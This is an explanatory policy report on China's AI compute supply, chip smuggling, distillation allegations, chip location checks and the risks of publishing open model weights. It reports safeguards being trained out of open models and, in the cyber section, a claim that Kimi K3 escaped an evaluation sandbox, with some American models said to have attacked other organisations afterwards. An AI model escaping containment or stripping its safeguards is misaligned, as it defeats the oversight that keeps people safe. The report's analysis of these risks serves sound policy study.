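In spring 2026, ChinaTalk added up every source of China's chip supply to try to determine whether the country depends on American chips. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

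| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chinese chips supply only about a third of this total. The rest comes from foreign designs, mostly Nvidia's, which supports Amodei's claim that China relies on them. The measure probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips, since ChinaTalk doubts that they reach their advertised speed in practice. But it also understates the performance of the H20, because it ignores that chip's fast memory.

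A second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only that its estimates are right to within a factor of ten.

Published figures for China's share of world compute range from 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points and chips rented abroad about 5 more. That would bring the share to about 13%, close to the 14% that ChinaTalk's total implies. The UN panel's 15% covers only the 500 largest AI supercomputers.

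Rented compute is the largest and least certain source. Renting was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, and much of the capacity is in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have had large clusters built. ChinaTalk suspects that they can't use this capacity for large-scale training because sending data over long distances takes too long. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another, so if they are all in one Malaysian data centre, the distance to Beijing matters much less. The new rule could therefore cut China's training capacity by more than ChinaTalk's suspicion implies, if the Commerce Department can enforce it.

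### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute physically in China.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. Then they increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000.

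Their other method estimated sales inside China, where reselling restricted chips isn't illegal. They multiplied the number of dealers in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sold per year (about 200 to 12,000). They then added a share for buyers who don't use dealers, and reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The combined range is narrower than the evidence justifies. The researchers averaged random draws from the two estimates, which they acknowledge narrows the range. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000). The detection rate is also largely a guess, and a rate of 10% would imply a very different total from a rate of 80%.

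Earlier estimates fall within the same range. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and that these made up 10% (the median estimate) of the training capacity China acquired that year. But the three estimates aren't independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from the CNAS model. They are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 chips to 312,000 after news of one alleged scheme.

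Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of reported smuggling cases, and no court had decided either when Epoch AI published. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The second case concerns Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found hardware equivalent to about 86,000. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* covers a joint government statement that confirmed the investigation but announced no charges against the company. The statement said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other smuggling investigations.

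Trade statistics provide a separate check on the smuggling estimates above because they don't depend on catching smugglers. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Errors in customs records could explain some of the gap, but smuggling on this scale would fit the estimates.

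The alleged cases of chip diversion on Epoch AI's list, if true, would alone equal about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's claim that the known diversion is negligible compared with the capacity China already has.

Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, when China could not buy the H20. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Informants could help uncover the part of smuggling that Epoch AI had to guess at, since employees and business partners often know about a scheme long before an inspector does.

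### Distillation as a way round the limits

Amodei says distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) lets China partly evade the chip limits and can bring its best models to within a few months of American ones, though not ahead. If he is right, chip controls keep American models ahead, but distillation removes most of the lead time that supporters value.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. In February 2026 it named three laboratories and said their activity undermined export controls (Fortune, 2026). It accused one of them, Moonshot AI, of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts. In June it made its largest allegation, that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, 2026). Alibaba disputes this.

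A provider might struggle to notice this activity because, spread evenly, it comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which could pass for one busy programmer. The figures are Anthropic's own, and even if they are correct, they don't measure how much any Chinese model improved as a result. Fortune also noted that Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train its models.

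On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Chinese buyers were barred from getting Blackwell chips, so acquiring the servers could have been illegal, but renting them in Thailand was probably legal at the time.

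These remain allegations. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported the next day that Moonshot had not responded publicly. Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together.

K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, which Sacks took as a warning that the United States could lose. The implications for export controls depend on whether the accusation is true. If Moonshot relied on Blackwell chips and on Fable's outputs, the controls have gaps, and better enforcement might restore the US lead. If it didn't, Chinese developers can come close to the frontier with much less compute than Amodei suggests, and tighter chip rules would achieve less.

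### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chips that buyers import legally and then move to China. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. The version in the defence bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion.

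Exporters could meet the requirement with site inspections, sworn statements from buyers or electronic signals, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Signals are the hardest to evade. They are also the cheapest, according to a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

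One signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key, stored so that the owner can't easily copy it.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the exchange took.
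5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Other servers can repeat the test to narrow down the location.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × (round-trip time − signing time), with both times in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds, not counting the time to sign, the chip must be within about 800 kilometres. It could be in a data centre in Malaysia, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

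A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in China can't appear to be near Singapore unless someone has extracted its key. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, though, because the network may be congested, and a chip that never replies may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Officials would still have to visit in these cases.

Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass every check, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. Only customer checks like those in the November rule could help with such rentals, which are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table.

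The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although such software may be easier to fool than a timed signal from the chip itself.

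The Chip Security Act would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. That would make smuggled chips much less useful, but it would also give licence issuers the power over other people's computing that Sastry and colleagues warned about.

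## What are the risks and benefits of publishing model weights?

Anyone can copy published model weights, which makes them harder for inspectors to track than smuggled chips. The case for limiting publication depends on how much danger a release adds to what already exists, and on what benefits people would lose without it.

### What changes at publication

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see every request. It can ban a customer, add a filter when someone finds a weakness, or withdraw the model. It loses these powers over any copy that it publishes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that users can run an open model on their own machines, change it freely and pass it on, while the developer can neither recall the copies nor watch what people do with them. (Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging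 Face and other organisations that publish or host open models.)

Licence conditions do little to control who uses published weights or what they use them for. Meta tried to restrict who could get its first LLaMA model in 2023, but copies spread. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's later models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited.

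Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with more training. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusals fell to almost zero and the model kept its general abilities. Some users weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

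People also get around the safeguards on closed models, so the difference is one of degree. Size also limits who can run an open model. Kimi K3, the Chinese model at the centre of the summer's dispute, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Most users will therefore rely on a hosting company, which knows what models it runs and could watch for misuse, though an attacker with enough hardware could run the model without one.

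### What people gain

Open models allow research that closed ones don't. Scientists need the weights to study how a model works internally, and a closed model's filters can block the outputs a safety researcher wants to examine. Companies also regularly retire closed models, after which others can't repeat experiments on them. But some research needs more than the weights. Finding where a model's biases come from, for example, requires the training data, which most open-weight developers don't release.

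Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. They also don't have to worry that a provider will change the model or switch it off. But James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, warns in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that users may not know what is in an open-weight model if they can't examine its origins.

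Competition from open models can lower prices. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute calculated that, at advertised prices, running one long test of hacking ability would cost about $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as the older of the two closed models, while DeepSeek V4-Pro was weaker than both. Low prices also help attackers, but customers clearly value them. According to a Mozilla report, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

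Publishing weights can also benefit the developer. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model on their own chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says US export controls make this strategy more attractive to Chinese companies but don't fully explain it.

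The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best recent example of open weights helping defenders. The company's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. An American company could have solved the problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, as some already do for defensive research. But a victim may not have time to apply during an attack, and academics who study attack methods find such access much harder to get.

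### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a fair assessment should measure marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
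4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The marginal risk of publishing model weights varies a great deal between harms. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found a considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were using to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Photoshop could already do this, but it took more skill, and closed image models could block such requests. The paper judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. It also examined seven earlier studies of different harms and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps of its framework for assessing risk, though it noted that this didn't make those studies wrong.

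The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of, and its authors did not apply it to scenarios in which AI escapes human control. They mostly acknowledge these limits. The result also depends on what a new open model is compared with. The model may add little to what a criminal could already do with existing open models, but a lot to what they could do with a closed model that has working safeguards.

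A series of releases can also add up to a large risk even if each one adds little. Wallace and colleagues made this point about their own work, and said developers should also look at absolute risk. Epoch AI's general capability index shows how this could happen. DeepSeek's R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025, and later open models scored 145.8 in July, 146.5 in December, 148.2 in January 2026 and 151.6 in April. Each step was less than four points, which is within the uncertainty of the scores, but the total rise was 9.4 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparing each new model only with the previous one would miss the total rise. A regulator could instead compare new models with those available on a fixed date, or set a level of ability that no open model may exceed.

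### A biological case

Suppose a person with little laboratory experience wants to produce a known virus. Much of the information they need is already online, and two early studies found that language models didn't significantly improve access to it. Existing defences include checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The question is therefore whether an AI model helps with the parts of the work that a web search doesn't, such as working out why an experiment failed.

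Written tests suggest that it could. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. But people who can get good answers from a model may still fail at the laboratory work itself, and the best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came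 from.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference could have been chance (P = 0.059). The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a higher share of the AI group reached 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

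These results make a large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they don't exclude a modest one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to get. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since better models and more practised users could do more.

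The trial used closed models, the strongest of which scored between about 143 and 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed that range in April 2026. If general ability tracks ability in biology, the trial gives a rough idea of what a novice could have done with an open model that spring, but it is a poor guide to stronger models released since.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by contrast, tried to find the worst case. Researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing time might. Even then it was worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about equal to o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's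 safety advisers concluded the model hadn't reached the company's "High" level, at which it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that more data or better tools could have produced a stronger result. They also didn't give competing open models the same training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The conclusion applies only to gpt-oss at the time of the study. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and open models have advanced a good deal since.

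### A cyber case

Criminals who want to break into a company's network already have tools that search for software flaws automatically, and companies already defend themselves with several layers of security and pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model to automate the search. Open models have improved a lot since then, as the tests of Kimi K3 show.

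Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already tested it, and on 23 July they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measured how far it could get towards a working attack. The other test was to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

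| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Top US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 also completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and actions that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences.

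K3's marginal risk depends on which models it is compared with. It was only moderately better than GLM-5.2, which was already public, and far worse than the best closed models. But the agencies tested the closed models with their safeguards turned off to measure their full ability, and ordinary customers don't get those versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. A criminal whom the American companies would block might therefore gain more from K3 than you would expect from its scores.

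The assessment also has gaps, since it estimated K3's overall cyber ability from the browser test alone and did not cover biology. K3 may also be hard to contain. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports a claim by the security company Frontier Security that K3 escaped from an AISI test environment. Unlike some American models, it did not then attack other organisations.

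### How far behind are open models?

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI measured this lag by matching each open model to an older closed model that performed similarly. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from about 4 months earlier on short cyber tasks and one from about 7 months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

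| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |

The true gap may be larger. Developers can train models to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

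AISI also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will quickly match the unusually large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 browser tests, which suggests that it had not caught up with the best closed models by July.

### Does wide access help attackers or defenders more?

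In software, defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code with the same models attackers use, and they usually know their own systems better. When they find a flaw, they can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. If closed models stay ahead of open ones, defenders can also use them to find flaws before open models let everyone run the same search.

But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Many organisations install updates late, and a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install them at all. Cheap open models also let attackers try repeatedly. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. If that were its true success rate and each attempt were independent, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues note that repeated attempts are practical when an attacker is searching public code in private, but riskier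 on a live network, where failed attempts can alert defenders.

Open models probably help well-run software companies defend themselves, but put organisations that are slow to update at greater risk. Defenders could improve this balance by using the months before open models catch up, but the delay achieves little if they don't.

Defense is harder in biology than in software because nobody can patch the human body remotely. Even if a model helped design a vaccine within days, an engineered virus could spread while people tested the vaccine, manufactured it and gave it to millions of patients. Wide access to a model would also help defenders less, since a few expert laboratories with closed models could do much of the vaccine design.

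The physical work that slows vaccine development also slows attackers, and the trial suggests that most novices failed at it in 2025. Biological misuse therefore seems less likely than cyber misuse for now, but one successful biological attack could do far more damage. That potential damage is a reason to be stricter about biological knowledge than about hacking skills when deciding what to publish, even though there is stronger evidence that hacking is a danger now.

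### Safer ways to publish

One way to reduce the danger is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

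However, *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. OpenAI's worst-case study suggests that this matters, because web browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved at biology. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also far smaller than K3, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge.

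OpenAI had less success with its own filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Halving the data may leave enough for a model to learn the subject. Stricter filtering could work better, but it would also make a model less useful to biologists with legitimate questions.

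Modular training is meant to avoid that trade-off. Researchers at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic have worked on training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in separate parts of the network, which the developer can remove. The developer could then publish the model without those parts and offer the full version to approved laboratories. Developers would still have to recognise dangerous material, and users could still supply the removed information themselves.

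Neither approach works as well for hacking as it does for biology. A general-purpose model can do without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it. When gpt-oss failed at cyber tasks, it was usually because of weak general skills, such as time management and tool use, and specialised training barely helped. Developers will improve those skills because ordinary customers want them, so open models will probably get better at hacking even if nobody trains them for it.

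## Which limits on publishing weights do advocates support?

The main proposals would not ban open-weight models outright. They differ on what a developer must do before publishing a very capable one, and they range from monitoring developments to banning publication above a set threshold.

### From monitoring to mandatory tests

The mildest policy leaves developers free to publish while the government collects evidence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on open-weight models in February 2024, and in July it advised against restricting them. It recommended that officials collect data, weigh risks against benefits, and act if the evidence justified it, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, *NTIA report on open-weight AI models*.

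Monitoring works only if officials spot a danger before weights are published, because they can't recall them afterwards. Withers (2024), writing for CNAS in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, said that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag between closed models and comparable open ones. A 2024 Epoch AI study that Özcan and colleagues cite put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By 2026 most estimates were between four and seven months. The studies used different tests, but an agency that had counted on a growing lag would have had less time than it planned for.

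Voluntary testing is a stricter option. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which companies could submit their most capable models for government review. For an open model, the review has to happen before the company releases the weights. The British and American testing agencies showed that this is possible when they published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, though neither agency could have delayed the release.

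Officials can also delay the release of test results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a CNAS researcher who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the findings then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The researcher estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, including of Chinese models.

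In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes allowing models into the American market only if they pass such tests. China already has a similar rule for censorship, which requires developers to show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets its content controls before offering it to the public.

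The same test would be easier for a closed developer to pass, because it can count its filters and customer bans as safeguards. A realistic test of an open model would remove its refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The first test also matters more for an open model. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes withdrawing a model from the market if later tests find a flaw, which would work for hosted copies but not for downloaded ones.

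Neither proposal says what result would count as a failure. Without a pass mark, mandatory testing produces information but doesn't limit publication.

### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose giving less access to more dangerous models. A developer would first test whether a model poses specific threats, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The developer could publish a low-risk model as usual. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose identity and credentials the developer had checked could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment in which they never receive the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then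 have no access to them.

Advocates want common thresholds because companies currently decide for themselves. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no shared standard required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

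Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest part of the plan, as the spread of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. One careless or dishonest researcher can make the weights public for good. Sandboxes avoid that problem, but developers have to pay to run them, and researchers can do only the experiments the sandbox allows.

### Liability for modified copies

CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, as an example of a proposal to limit the distribution of open models. The bill nearly became law, and would have made developers legally responsible for what other people did with their models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties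 or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. It contained no general ban on publishing, but developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

This duty extended to modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took over responsibility only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have been responsible for a copy without safeguards. This mattered a great deal to developers who wanted to publish weights, but little to those with closed models, whose weights outsiders don't have.

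Open-model developers also objected to a requirement that they be able to shut a model down, since they can't switch off copies held by other people. Wiener narrowed it to copies under the developer's control. Developers remained responsible for modified copies, which critics compared to blaming a toolmaker for a burglary. Supporters answered that reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard, so a company that had filtered its training data and tested the model with its safeguards removed would have a defence. They were probably right about careful developers, but no court had decided what reasonable care means for something its maker can never recall, and that uncertainty alone might have stopped some developers from publishing weights.

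Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. SB 53, which California passed a year later, lets developers decide whether to publish weights.

### Export controls on weights

US export controls on AI models have not covered published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for some exports of closed weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it excluded open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. *The Open Weight Paradox* traces the exclusion to a principle of American export law, under which technology that anyone can obtain and pass on counts as "published" and needs no licence. The result was perverse from a safety point of view, because a developer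 might need a licence to send closed weights to one foreign customer but not to publish open weights for everyone.

The second attempt concerned models running on a company's own servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The law is still unsettled on whether a provider "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

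The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as access without borders. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the release the market's reply. Z.ai must have finished the model before it heard about the letter, but the timing helped its marketing.

Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls could apply before release, when a single company holds the weights and a government knows whom to address. They could also apply to hosting companies, since few people own enough hardware to run a model as large as K3. A third option is to control chips. None of these measures would affect a copy already on an attacker's own servers.

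Requiring a license to publish weights would be much more disruptive. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. It recommends judging each model individually.

### The dispute over Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 turned this policy debate into a lobbying fight. On 20 July 2026, four days after the release, Axios reported that officials had explored ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning the models outright. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, lists procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings among the options. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a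 licence to access their technology.

On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They also wanted the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and to address unlawful copying through targeted laws that do not restrict ordinary distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model and that the letter never mentioned China.

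Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic was not among them.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter that these models increase competition and give customers more control, but disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would shield companies like his from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory tests.

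The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific Chinese models and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions. If the report is right, OpenAI was lobbying for restrictions while its name was on a letter opposing them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, that Chinese progress showed the need for a national framework and was not an argument against openness. The company had not described that framework in detail.

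In Anthropic's case, the report doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, because someone can oppose a ban on all open models and still want action against particular Chinese companies. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that this is the real aim. It argues that a crackdown on distillation could remove Chinese models from the market based on unproven allegations, while American open models stayed. Amodei's statement doesn't rule this out, because it calls for policies to "deter" distillation without specifying them.

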